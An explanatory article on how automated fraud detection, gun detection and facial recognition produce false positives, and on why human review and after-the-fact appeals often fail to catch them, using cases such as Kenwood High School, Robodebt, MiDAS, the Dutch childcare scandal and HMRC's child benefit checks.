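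The project manager wanted about another year of testing, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official in charge, ended the pilot in November 2023. He later said he would have found it hard to justify a trial in which the algorithm showed "enormous bias". The city went back to relying on caseworkers, although it had found in its own analysis that they too were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on Smart Check, objected that going back to caseworkers also meant accepting a biased process. His criticism is fair, but the model had not been shown to be better, and stopping it spared applicants the extra investigations.

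Before the pilot, Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, had objected that equal results for migrants as a whole could still hide worse results for migrant women, or for migrant women in certain districts. Developers can test more combinations, but each one contains fewer people, so its error rates are less certain. De Zwart suggested building an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. If it flagged someone wrongly, that person might receive an unnecessary letter. In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts similarly argues for addressing the causes of discrimination instead of adding a technical correction afterwards, and suggests that preventing fraud might be better than detecting it.

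### Eight of ten false face alerts

In London, where the numbers were even smaller, eight of the ten people whom police cameras wrongly matched in the year to September 2025 were Black. According to the BBC, the Metropolitan Police said this was "based on a very small sample size", and the force's report said the imbalance was not statistically significant. The campaign group Big Brother Watch called the figure disturbing.

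Even ten false alerts can be informative, depending on who was scanned. If the software was equally likely to mismatch anyone and one in five of the people scanned were Black, the chance that eight or more of the ten alerts would concern Black people is less than one in 10,000. The chance rises to about 5% if half of those scanned were Black, and to about 17% if 60% were. By the usual 5% standard, the police's statement would therefore hold only if Black people made up roughly half or more of those scanned, or if the force had tested a different comparison. The calculation assumes that the ten alerts were independent, which would be wrong if, for example, one watchlist photograph had caused several of them.

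To settle the question, the police would need to know the ethnic make-up of the people scanned at each location. They immediately delete the biometric data of people who do not match, so they would have to estimate the make-up separately, perhaps with observers or a survey. They could also add the ethnicity of the 17 people falsely matched between January and October 2026, which would nearly triple the sample.

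Even a clear difference in false alert rates could come from the makeup of the watchlist rather than from the software being worse at telling Black faces apart. If the watchlist contained a high proportion of Black people, Black passers-by would have more chances of resembling someone on it. A controlled test could separate these causes by comparing volunteers from each ethnic group with the same balanced watchlist, at the threshold the police use. The test would need a very large number of comparisons, because at one false alert per 315,000 faces, a million scans would produce only about three.

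### When every organisation makes the same mistake

Two groups can have identical error rates while a few people within them suffer most of the errors. Suppose 1,000 creditworthy people each apply to ten lenders, and every lender wrongly refuses 10% of them, for a total of 1,000 wrongful refusals. If the lenders' mistakes are unrelated, each person gets one wrongful refusal on average, and the chance that all ten lenders refuse a given person is one in ten billion. If all ten lenders use the same model and data, the same 100 people are refused by every lender and cannot borrow, while the other 900 are never refused.

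Organisations do share systems in this way. According to the Pulitzer Center, Amsterdam and Leiden both used an older tool called the Fraud Scorecard, which took into account an applicant's education, neighbourhood and gender, and whether they had children. Someone it wrongly rated as suspicious in one city could have got the same rating after moving to the other. Similarly, any business that bought TransUnion's name-check add-on and requested Sergio Ramirez's report could have received the same false alert.

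Buying different software may not prevent this if the programs rely on the same evidence. In the Dutch births competition, the best register model missed 36% of the people who had a child. All five top models missed the same 21% of these people, which is more than half of those the best model missed. If each model had missed about 36% and their errors had been unrelated, fewer than 1% would have been missed by all five.

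These figures measure how far errors overlap, but not how much harm the overlap does. They suggest that a second opinion from another supplier would help some people, but that people with misleading records would often get the same wrong answer again. Different evidence, such as a recent payslip or an interview, would probably help them more.

An organisation that checks only its own error rate cannot detect this pattern. In the invented example, each of the ten lenders would wrongly refuse 10% of creditworthy applicants, whether the refusals all fell on the same 100 people or were spread across nearly everyone. To tell the difference, an auditor would have to link the ten lenders' decisions about each person.

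## Why human checks often fail to stop a false alarm

An auditor who linked ten lenders' decisions would find the wrongful refusals only after they had happened. To catch mistakes earlier, organisations usually have a person check the system's score before acting on it. That person may miss the error, or may notice it and still fail to stop the response, as happened at a Maryland school in October 2025.

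### The alert at Kenwood High School

On the evening of 20 October, 16-year-old Taki Allen was holding a bag of Doritos while he and three teammates waited outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County for a ride home from football practice. The county's schools use Gun Detect, a program from Omnilert that searches security camera footage for objects that look like guns.

People check each alert twice. Matthews (2026), in *What is Omnilalert?*, explains that alerts above a set threshold go first to Omnilert's own monitoring staff, who can forward them to the school system. According to Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff & Community Update* (2025), trained staff in its Department of School Safety then either validate an alert and notify the police, or cancel it. Principals and other staff also receive alerts and cancellations, but only for awareness. The school system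 gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert for review |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department liaison review the alert and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct because it is after school hours |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, responding to a report of a suspicious person with a weapon |

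According to the complaint summarised in *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026), eight officers ran towards the boys, several with guns drawn. They made all four kneel, handcuffed them and searched them, but found no gun. Allen later went into therapy, and his grandfather told The Banner, a Baltimore news outlet, that Allen avoids the benches where he had been sitting.

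### Findings and allegations

Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education reported in November 2025 that the position and angle of the student's hand movement had triggered the alert, rather than the bag alone. The principal reported the alert to others after colleagues had already cancelled it. She had opened it in a text message, followed a link to the video and enlarged the image. The investigators found that zooming in this way on a phone could cause someone to overlook the text announcing the cancellation. The principal told them she noticed that text only after police had cleared the school grounds.

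The investigators could not confirm that staff received the in-person training the school system described, because nobody produced attendance records. According to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*, they also found that the school system loses control of an alert once police are involved.

The four students sued Omnilert, the county, its school board and individual officials on 17 November 2026. Their lawyers' press release, the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law's *Lawyers' Committee Files Lawsuit on Behalf of Black Students Detained and Searched* (2026), goes beyond the inspector general's findings and alleges that the software put the probability of a gun at 90% and that school officials knew it regularly produced false alerts. The Committee's *Four Black teenagers deserved safety… They were met with guns* also alleges that Omnilert's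 reviewers missed the error and that the principal sent the school's police officer a screenshot without checking whether the alert was still active. No court has yet ruled on these claims.

The lawsuit also alleges, citing the inspector general, that more than 99% of alerts in the county's schools were false positives. The inspector general's finding was narrower. Matthews reports that Omnilert's monitoring filtered out 96% of the objects its software flagged, and that fewer than 1% of the alerts it forwarded over two years required a call to the police. Some of the other forwarded alerts were for replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look, so not all of them were mistakes.

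Omnilert's reviewers removed most of the needless alerts, but school staff still had to sort through more than 99 that did not require the police for each one that did. Of 1,000 flagged objects, the company would have forwarded about 40 to school staff, and on average fewer than one of those would have required the police.

These figures also make the alleged 90% hard to take literally. If it were a calibrated probability, about nine in ten alerts with that score would involve a gun. If we treat a call to the police as a rough sign of a real gun, that could be true only if at most about one in 90 forwarded alerts scored that high. Otherwise, the score was the software's measure of how closely an object resembled a gun, and anyone who read it as a probability would be badly misled.

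In October 2025 Omnilert called the alert a false positive but said its system had responded as designed. Campus Safety's *Bag of Chips Mistaken for Gun by Maryland High School* (2025) reports that a spokesman blamed the lighting, the bag's colouring and the way Allen held it. After the students sued, the company apologised to them and their families. WCBM's *Students sue Baltimore Co. schools and AI company after bag of chips* (2026) quotes Omnilert's defence that the software sends anything that could be a firearm to trained people because "missing a real gun is the worst possible outcome". Omnilert also said that school staff cancelled the alert within about two minutes and that everyone who had received it was notified. The company faces another lawsuit over a real gun that its software allegedly missed at Antioch High School in Nashville.

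The inspector general found no evidence that the software was biased, reasoning that it examines objects and does not consider race or gender. But software that ignores race can still raise more false alarms about one group, for instance if it has more trouble separating a dark object from a dark hand. Testing for this would require comparing false alarm rates between groups. Allen's grandfather also asked whether the principal would have reported the alert if the boys had been white. We couldn't learn that by testing the software, because reporting the alert was the principal's decision.

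### Why the cancellation did not stop the police

Omnilert's reviewers let the image through, but the company wants them to forward anything doubtful. Three people at School Safety then looked at the image and correctly rejected it within two minutes. The decisive failure came eleven minutes after the cancellation, when the principal acted on the original alert and neither she nor the school's police officer confirmed that it was still active.

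Cancelling the alert meant that School Safety would not call the police, but others still could. The image had already reached 15 people, five in the school system and ten in the police department, and the correction came in a separate message that each of them had to notice. Omnilert's point that everyone was notified is a weak defence, because people can receive a message without reading it.

Each handover also removed information. The alert began as a computer-flagged image that reviewers could reject. By the time the first patrol officer arrived, it had become a report of a suspicious person with a weapon. According to the complaint, one officer said after the search, "It's the Omnilert", so at least that officer knew or guessed where the report had come from. The police department's liaison had helped to cancel the alert 17 minutes before the responding officers arrived, but Simpson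 writes that they had not seen the cancellation.

Sending an alert to more people can make a false response more likely. If each of 15 recipients independently had a 1% chance (an invented figure) of overlooking a cancellation and calling the police, the chance that at least one would call is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or about 14%. But a longer list also protects against the opposite error, because someone may notice a real gun that School Safety wrongly dismissed. The school system can keep that protection by letting recipients challenge a cancellation with School Safety, while only the people who have reviewed the evidence decide whether to call the police.

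The inspector general recommended that the school system reconsider how many people receive alerts, use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, and train senior staff and police twice a year. The school system said it would adopt the recommendations, and it retrained administrators in November 2025. The students' lawyers want cancellations to appear automatically in the police dispatch system, and they want dispatchers to check an alert's status before sending anyone. This seems stronger than training alone because it would still work when a frightened principal is looking at an enlarged picture on a phone.

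### Why a face search can put an innocent person first

The live cameras on London's streets compare each passer-by with a watchlist. In a criminal investigation, police often start with a picture of one unknown suspect and search for a match in a database that may hold millions of photographs. The software turns each face into a list of numbers, measures how far each list is from the suspect's, and ranks the most similar faces.

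When police search a database for a culprit's face, some face will always be the most similar. If the culprit is not in the database, that face belongs to an innocent person, and a larger database will usually contain a closer lookalike. Police can set a minimum similarity score for matches, but an innocent person who strongly resembles the culprit may still exceed it.

Suppose police run 100 searches, and the culprit is in the database in only 50 of them. The software ranks the culprit first in 45 of those 50. If detectives always arrest the person at the top of the list, they arrest the right person 45 times and an innocent person 55 times. Software that never ranked anyone above a culprit who was in the database would still lead them to 50 innocent people. (These numbers are invented.)

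When facial recognition software matches a suspect to a photograph from a crime, a detective who compares the two images adds less protection than one might expect. The software picked this person out of millions because of the resemblance, so seeing that the two look alike mostly repeats the search result. An eyewitness who picks the same person from a set of photographs may be responding to the same resemblance. Evidence about where the person was at the time of the crime is far more useful, because an innocent lookalike has no reason to have been nearby.

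### Angela Lipps and Richard Dillon

Police in Fargo, North Dakota, were looking for a woman who had used a fake military ID to withdraw tens of thousands of dollars from bank accounts. The Fargo news station WDAY reported in 2026 that facial recognition software pointed to Angela Lipps, a grandmother in Tennessee. A detective judged from her driving licence photograph and social media pictures that her facial features, build and hair matched the suspect's.

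US marshals arrested Lipps in Tennessee in July 2025. She spent nearly four months in jail there before officers took her to North Dakota. Her lawyer then obtained her bank records, which showed deposits and everyday purchases in Tennessee, more than 1,200 miles from Fargo, around the time of the frauds. Prosecutors dropped the charges, and she left jail on Christmas Eve. By these dates, she spent a little over five months in jail, though *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* (McConvey, 2026) rounds it to six.

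The detective checked the match only by looking at more pictures of the same face. Before asking for Lipps's arrest, detectives could have sought the bank records, which existed the whole time she was in jail, or looked for any sign that she had travelled to North Dakota. Lipps told WDAY that nobody from the Fargo police phoned her before the arrest. In her lawsuit, she alleges that police treated the search result as probable cause, the legal standard for an arrest, without corroborating evidence.

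CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition* reports that police in Jacksonville Beach, Florida, arrested Richard Dillon in 2023 and accused him of trying to entice a child out of a McDonald's. Dillon told officers he had been more than 300 miles away, but they did not accept his alibi. The key evidence against it was a facial recognition match. The authorities later cleared him, and in June 2026 he joined a lawsuit that accuses police of letting the software "stand in for an investigation".

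CBS News counts more than a dozen wrongful arrests linked to facial recognition in recent years. These are only the known cases, and they don't give an error rate because nobody knows how many searches police have run or how many wrongful arrests remain undiscovered. McConvey (2026), in *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, attributes the Florida arrests to police who treated candidate matches as grounds for arrest instead of leads to investigate.

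### When the software is right and the staff are wrong

People can also turn a correct alert into a false positive. On 7 November 2026, staff and security guards at a Sainsbury's in Bromley, south London, escorted out Monia Indge, a 58-year-old former teacher with terminal cancer, and told her she was banned for life. The shop uses FaceWatch, which compares customers' faces with a watchlist of people whom retailers accuse of theft, aggression or other antisocial behaviour.

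Tech Times UK's *Terminal Cancer Patient Wrongly Banned From Sainsbury's Over Facial Recognition Blunder* (2026) reports that the facial recognition system flagged someone else, and that an employee confused the patient, Indge, with that person. A similar thing happened to Oleh Sinkevych at another London branch two weeks earlier. FaceWatch says that its software correctly identified the people it was looking for in both cases, and that the human check failed. The company has an interest in blaming the check rather than its software, but Sainsbury's also acknowledged human error in Indge's case.

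If FaceWatch is right, a test of its software would count both alerts as true positives, and a more accurate algorithm would not have helped either customer. The staff needed to compare the customer in front of them with the picture in the alert before approaching anyone, and to look again when the customer protested. Sinkevych says the two employees refused to talk about it when he asked what he had done. He thinks the software leads staff to "switch off their own judgement".

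The distinction matters when an organisation decides what to fix. At Kenwood the software made the first mistake, people corrected it, and another person undid the correction. In the shops, according to the company, people made the only mistake. An organisation that records every such incident as a "facial recognition error" or a "false alert" may pay for better software when the problem is how staff use it.

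### Experiments with deliberately wrong advice

Arrests and lawsuits show that reviewers can fail, but not how often, because few people hear about the false alarms reviewers stop. Researchers can measure the effect of bad advice by planting errors in it and seeing who accepts them.

In the 2023 mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions from a supposed AI misled even very experienced radiologists. The radiologists first saw 10 mammograms with correct suggestions, which gave them a reason to trust the system. They then saw 40 more, 12 of which came with wrong suggestions. That 30% error rate is far higher than a hospital would knowingly accept, which is another reason not to apply the results directly to a working clinic.

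*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors were asked to diagnose six written cases. Half of the doctors could consult correct advice from ChatGPT. The other half could consult ChatGPT advice that the researchers had altered to include errors in three of the six cases. The first group scored 85% on average and the second 73%, although all 44 doctors had taken a course on AI that covered how to evaluate its answers critically.

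The 12-point gap probably understates the effect of a bad answer, because the second group also received good advice on three cases. If performance on those three did not change, the wrong advice lowered the doctors' performance on the other three by about 23 points. The sample was small, and written cases leave out the patient, who might have contradicted the chatbot. But the researchers assigned the doctors at random, so the inserted errors most likely explain the difference. Evidently, the doctors could still be misled after being trained in how AI fails.

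The effort required to disagree with an AI also affects whether people catch its errors. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, randomly assigned 2,784 people to versions of a labelling task with AI suggestions. Some participants had to correct any suggestion they marked as wrong, while others only had to mark it. Those who had to make corrections engaged less and accepted more wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors than people who favoured it. The participants were not professionals making decisions about real patients or prisoners, but many review jobs create the same incentive, because approving an alert takes one click and rejecting it requires an explanation.

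A label can change how people judge a photograph. In *Human-algorithm teaming in face recognition*, Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020) asked volunteers to rate how similar two faces were. Volunteers gave higher ratings when a label said the faces had already been judged to be the same person. This happened whether the label credited a computer or a human, which suggests that removing the computer's name from an alert would do little good. A principal who receives a picture labelled as a possible gun, or a detective who receives a face labelled as a match, is given a conclusion before judging the image.

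People can still do better with AI advice than without it. Rosbach and colleagues tested 28 pathology experts on estimating the share of tumour cells in tissue images. AI advice improved their estimates overall, but in 7% of cases it led them to abandon a correct estimate for a wrong one. An organisation therefore wants reviewers who can tell right advice from wrong, since a reviewer who rejected all of it would lose the benefit of the correct advice.

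### When people stop responding to alarms

Frequent false alarms push people the other way, toward ignoring alarms. In a 1995 laboratory experiment, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton had students work on a main task while alarms sounded, and varied the share of alarms that were true from 25% to 75%. About 90% of the students roughly matched their response rate to that share, so if a quarter of the alarms were true, they responded to about a quarter. Unless people can tell which alarms are true, responding to only a quarter of them means ignoring about three quarters of the real ones.

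Bonafide and colleagues (2015) found a similar pattern when they filmed nurses responding to patient monitor alarms at a children's hospital. Only about 13% of alarms in intensive care, and 1% on an ordinary ward, required action. The more needless alarms a nurse had encountered in the previous two hours, the longer the nurse took to respond to the next one. The study was observational, so some of the delay may reflect busier shifts rather than lost trust in the alarms.

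Reviewers may also become worse at recognising real threats when those threats are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, had people look for tools among other objects on a screen. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. A person who checks hundreds of harmless images from school cameras for each real gun is closer to the 1% condition.

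At Kenwood, by contrast, the principal took a false alarm seriously even though almost no alert in the county had required the police. Experiments on alarms describe how people behave on average over many trials, but a principal may receive few alerts, has no time to learn how reliable they are, and knows what could happen if she ignored a real gun. School Safety staff, who see far more alerts, are more likely to become slow or careless. The same false alarm rate can therefore lead one person to dismiss real alarms and another to act on false ones.

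### How much a swayed reviewer lets through

Suppose gun-detection software sends a reviewer 1,000 false alarms and 20 images of real guns over several years. One reviewer examines each image carefully and stops 90% of the false alarms, but wrongly cancels one real gun. Another is swayed by the high scores, stops only 40% of the false alarms and cancels no real guns. (All these numbers are invented.)

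| | False alarms passed on | Real guns passed on | Share of passed alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful reviewer | 100 | 19 | 16% |
| Reviewer swayed by the score | 600 | 20 | 3% |

The software is the same in both rows, and in both cases the vendor could truthfully say that a person reviews every alert. Yet the second reviewer lets through six times as many false alarms as the first. A buyer therefore needs to know both whether people review the alerts and what share of false alarms they stop.

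The careful reviewer missed a gun, so that reviewer is not automatically the better choice. The 500 extra false alarms are worth accepting only if missing one gun is more than 500 times as bad as passing on one false alarm. That may well be true if a false alarm means that School Safety spends two minutes looking at a picture, but the case is much weaker if it means that armed police surround four teenagers. Omnilert's reviewers therefore have reason to be lenient only as long as a dependable check stands between them and the police.

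A second reviewer, like software from a second supplier, can make the same mistakes as the first. If the first reviewer let 100 false alarms through and a careful second reviewer stopped 90% of them, only 10 would remain. But if both reviewers see the same blurred picture with the same score beside it for each alarm, all 100 could still get through.

### What makes review more effective

Asking people to decide before they see the AI's answer gives them their own judgement to compare it with. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people who chose ingredients to make meals lower in carbohydrates. Some saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others had to choose first, wait for the suggestion, or ask for it. The people given these extra steps followed wrong suggestions less often than those simply shown an explanation. But people liked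 the most effective designs least, so an employer under pressure to save time may remove them.

Deciding before seeing the AI's answer does not fully solve the problem. The pathology experts in Rosbach's study also made their own estimates, and still abandoned some correct ones when the AI disagreed. But recording the first answer lets a supervisor see when a reviewer changed their mind after seeing the AI's score, and check whether the change was an improvement. At a school, the reviewer could look at the footage and describe the object before seeing a red box around it or a score of 90%.

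Independent evidence is probably the most valuable addition, because it can expose an error that a reviewer would repeat by looking more closely at the original evidence. A bank statement would have cleared Lipps, and somebody at Kenwood could have looked at the boys from another camera or asked the coach who had just handed out the Doritos. Detroit's police agreed to require such evidence in 2024, when they settled a lawsuit by Robert Williams, whom they had wrongly arrested after a face search. They may no longer arrest someone based solely on a face search or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one.

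The evidence on whether more time helps reviewers is more mixed. In the pathology study, time pressure did not make experts give in to wrong advice more often, though it seemed to make those errors larger. School Safety rejected the Kenwood image in less than two minutes, while Fargo's detectives had weeks and still missed the error. Extra time helps if reviewers use it to get new evidence, such as a bank record, but helps much less if they spend it looking at the same picture.

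Reviewers also need the power to stop others from acting on alerts they have rejected. The staff at Kenwood had the authority to cancel an alert, but other people could still act on it. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law recommends requiring designated reviewers to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. Rejecting an alert should take no more effort than approving it, given Beck and colleagues' findings on people who had to correct the errors they reported.

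An organisation can test its reviewers by occasionally inserting images whose contents it already knows. Airport security services do this with pictures of weapons on X-ray screens. A school system would need to include harmless objects that look like guns as well as guns, since reviewers who forward every image as a gun would score perfectly on a test made up only of guns. It would also need to follow some test cancellations through to the dispatcher, because a test that ended when School Safety pressed "cancel" would have counted the Kenwood review as a success.

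## When a penalty takes effect before the error is checked

A check can prevent harm from a false alarm only if it happens before anyone acts. Some government programmes and online platforms act first. Their software finds that two records about a person disagree, or gives one of the person's photographs a high score. The organisation treats this as evidence of fraud, debt or a crime, stops the person's payments or closes their account, and asks them to explain only afterwards.

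A penalty that takes effect before anyone checks for errors reverses the burden of proof. An agency reclaiming money would normally have to show that a person owes it, but here the person has to show that they don't, often without knowing which record led to the accusation. They may need payslips from an employer that closed years ago, or proof that they never took a flight. If they miss the letter or the deadline, the agency treats their silence as confirmation.

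### What silence proves

In an invented example, an agency flags 1,000 people, of whom 400 are ineligible for their benefit and 600 are eligible. It writes to all of them and ends the benefit of anyone who does not reply. 360 of the ineligible people do not reply, and neither do 120 of the eligible people, because they have moved, are ill or do not understand the letter. A quarter of the 480 people who lose their benefit for not replying are therefore eligible. If the agency instead sends the letters to online accounts that most people no longer open, and 420 eligible people do not reply, more than half of those who lose their benefit this way are eligible.

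The agency may not notice these errors. Suppose it judges every reply correctly but records everyone who doesn't reply as a confirmed case. It would record 52% of flagged people as ineligible with the first letter and 82% with the second, though the true figure is 40% in both cases. Worse letters would make the programme look more accurate, and a model trained on those records would learn to associate fraud with whatever makes people slow to answer.

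### Michigan's unemployment system

In October 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) to decide claims and detect fraud. The state had said the $47 million system was designed to work without human intervention, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows UIA computer failures* (2016). The state had reason to want savings, since unemployment in Michigan had peaked at 15.3% and the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion in 2010, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024).

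According to allegations described by a federal appeals court in *Cahoo v. SAS Analytics* (2019), MiDAS looked for discrepancies between claimants' and employers' records. It could also spread someone's earnings evenly over three months, so a week without work looked like a week with pay. It then sent the person a questionnaire, sometimes through an online account they had stopped using. If they did not answer within ten days, the system recorded fraud, which could bring a penalty of up to four times the disputed benefits.

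This process treated a discrepancy as a sign that the agency had overpaid a claimant, and treated the overpayment as a sign that the claimant had lied. But an employer's typing error can also produce a discrepancy, and a payroll record contains no evidence of what the claimant intended.

MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases of fraud between late 2013 and mid-2015. The state reviewed some of them and found that 93% of those fraud findings were wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). Government Technology reports that the agency admitted falsely accusing about 20,000 people in cases that no employee had checked. Judging by these figures, the review probably covered about 21,500 cases, so the 93% does not apply to all 53,633. Staff had played some part in about 28,000 other cases, where the error rate was lower but still significant. The review tested only whether the fraud findings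 were right, so some of the people it cleared may still have been overpaid by mistake.

Appeals gave a similar result. The state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017). That figure alone would be weak evidence, because innocent people have more reason to appeal. But the auditor also found that the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, which kept some from appealing in time and would have made their cases look like undisputed fraud.

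Some innocent people were fined tens of thousands of dollars, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). In autumn 2015, the state unemployment agency said employees would start double-checking the system's findings. The state agreed to wider reforms in 2017 and to a $20 million settlement in 2022. According to the University of Michigan, the people covered by the settlement had waited nearly nine years.

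### Robodebt and averaged income

From 2015 to 2019, an Australian scheme known as Robodebt tried to recover welfare overpayments. Benefits depended on what a person earned in each fortnight, but the tax office's figures covered a whole year. The software divided the year's earnings by 26 and compared the result with what the person had reported for each fortnight. As the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) explains, the welfare agency inferred that anyone who had reported less than the average had under-reported their income. It invited them to rebut this and demanded repayment if they could not.

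Suppose a woman earns A$13,000 in the first half of the year, at A$1,000 a fortnight. She then loses her job, claims benefits for the other half, and correctly reports that she is earning nothing. The tax office has only the annual total, which averages A$500 a fortnight over the full year.

| | 13 fortnights in work | 13 fortnights on benefits |
|---|---|---|
| Real income per fortnight | A$1,000 | A$0 |
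| Averaged income per fortnight | A$500 | A$500 |
| Error per fortnight | A$500 too low | A$500 too high |

Averaging wrongly assigns A$6,500 of income to the months when she had none. Under a hypothetical rule that cuts her benefit by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$100 a fortnight, the software calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of the 13 fortnights, or A$2,600. She owes nothing, but to show this she has to prove when she earned the money. Her payslips could be several years old, because the scheme went back to the 2010–11 tax year.

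Averaging could also miss real overpayments. If the woman had claimed benefits while she was working and reported A$500 a fortnight instead of A$1,000, her reports would have matched the average, so the software would have found nothing wrong.

Income averaging gives the right answer for every fortnight only if a person earns the same amount in each. Peter Whiteford, a professor at the Australian National University, analysed government data for the Royal Commission into the Robodebt scheme. He found that among people on benefits who had earnings, almost nobody earned a completely stable amount, according to ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. This does not give an error rate, because some of the people accused may really have been overpaid, but averaging could not show which of them had been.

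The scheme raised an estimated A$1.73 billion in debts against about 433,000 people, according to *Accountability and justice*. The government pursued about 381,000 of these people, often through private debt collectors, for almost A$752 million. The New Daily's *Robodebt settlement approved* (2026) describes people who went without food or took their own lives as a result.

Several bodies could have stopped the scheme earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that a tribunal rejected income averaging in many individual appeals, but the scheme continued. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) later recommended publishing such decisions when they involve important legal conclusions, so that other people could use them. In 2017 the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about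 the government, concluded that the scheme was operating lawfully. The National Anti-Corruption Commission has since found that one senior official intentionally misled the Ombudsman, and that another misled colleagues who were preparing the proposal for the cabinet.

The scheme ended soon after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that parts of the averaging process were unlawful. The government cancelled the debts that relied on averaging and promised to refund what people had paid. It also paid about A$112 million in 2022 to settle a class action. In June 2026 a court approved another A$475 million in compensation. According to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, the law firm running the settlement expects to make fixed payments between October 2026 and March 2027, while people who chose an individual assessment must wait until at least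 mid-2028.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The national scandal that made Amsterdam wary when it built Smart Check involved a machine-learning model. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how, from 2013, the Dutch tax authority used the model to score applications for childcare benefit. The model learned from past examples of correct and incorrect applications, and non-Dutch nationality raised an applicant's score. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores but were not told why those applications had scored so high.

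The model caused only part of the harm. Officials also investigated whole groups of parents for using the same childminding agency. The Dutch National Ombudsman found in *Geen powerplay maar fair play* (2017) that the authority had been disproportionately harsh on 232 families in one such group. The authority had stopped their benefits before establishing whether each family was entitled to them.

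Under a strict reading of the law, parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the childcare costs could have to repay the whole year's benefit, often tens of thousands of euros, even if the shortfall was small. If the authority decided they had acted deliberately or with gross negligence, it could also refuse them a payment plan. Some parents who asked for their files received pages that officials had largely blacked out. A parliamentary committee concluded in *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented injustice", 2020) that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law, and the government resigned in January 2021.

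Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, and the count grew as more people came forward. The state offered each recognised victim at least €30,000. The victim count does not give the model's error rate, because it includes people officials found in other ways and leaves out anyone the model flagged correctly.

### Fixed rules and learned models

Robodebt and MiDAS mainly applied rules that people had written, while the Dutch model learned its patterns from past cases. Errors in a fixed rule are easier to predict. Anyone could have found the fault in Robodebt's income averaging by calculating the result by hand for someone who worked half the year. Finding the faults in a learned model usually requires testing it on many cases, and the model may pick up a pattern, such as a link with nationality, that its developers would never have written as a rule.

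But this difference would have done little for the people who received the letters. Even a simple rule is unclear to someone whose letter does not explain it. In all three countries, officials also decided separately what an unanswered letter meant, how large the penalty would be and when it would start. Replacing Robodebt's arithmetic with an accurate model would have reduced false debts, but anyone the model got wrong would still have needed old payslips to prove the error.

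### Child benefit and flight records

Britain's tax authority, HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), made a similar mistake in 2025. It pays child benefit to about 6.9 million families, who generally have to live in the UK. To find parents who had moved abroad, HMRC had claimants checked against the Home Office's airline passenger records. A family came under suspicion if the records suggested the claimant had been abroad for more than 12 weeks.

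The records were unreliable for this purpose. They showed who had planned to fly, including people who had cancelled their trip, but not who had come back by ferry, by train or across the Irish border. HMRC knew of these limits and ran a pilot in 2024. Experienced staff first looked for signs that the claimant still had a job in the UK, which removed 12% of the matches.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) reports that HMRC moved the employment check to the end of the process before the wider rollout. Experienced staff were not available, and HMRC thought the check was too complicated for the temporary staff who replaced them. The flight records also now covered five years instead of one, which HMRC noticed only later. From August to October 2025, HMRC suspended payments to 23,794 claimants and asked them to prove that they lived in the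 UK. For travel to most of Europe, claimants received a 14-page form with 73 questions.

HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, reported the results in a letter to Parliament (Marks, 2026). By 27 July 2026, HMRC had closed about 23,700 cases and found about 14,400 of the claimants (61%) eligible. In Northern Ireland, where many people fly from Dublin, it found 744 of 826 (90%) eligible.

The true share of false positives could be higher or lower than 61%. After complaints, HMRC let people confirm their eligibility by phone without documents, which probably let some ineligible people through. But HMRC's process was to end the benefit of anyone who did not respond, so some of those it classed as ineligible may have been eligible people who missed the letter. The number it classed as ineligible fell from about 9,600 in March to 9,300 in July as people asked it to reconsider and sent more evidence.

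In the pilot, HMRC found 61% of the claimants it contacted to be ineligible, compared with 50% in its other child benefit checks, and took this as support for suspending payments immediately. But in the pilot too, HMRC had ended the benefit of people who did not reply, so the 61% may include people counted as ineligible only because they did not answer its letters.

HMRC told the National Audit Office that staff, not software, decided to suspend each payment. Without the employment check, though, those staff had little more than the flight records to go on. An HMRC official later told MPs that the travel data "should only be the start of an enquiry", according to Civil Service World's *HMRC reinstates 17,000 frozen Child Benefit cases after checks error*, but in the 2025 rollout HMRC stopped payments at that stage.

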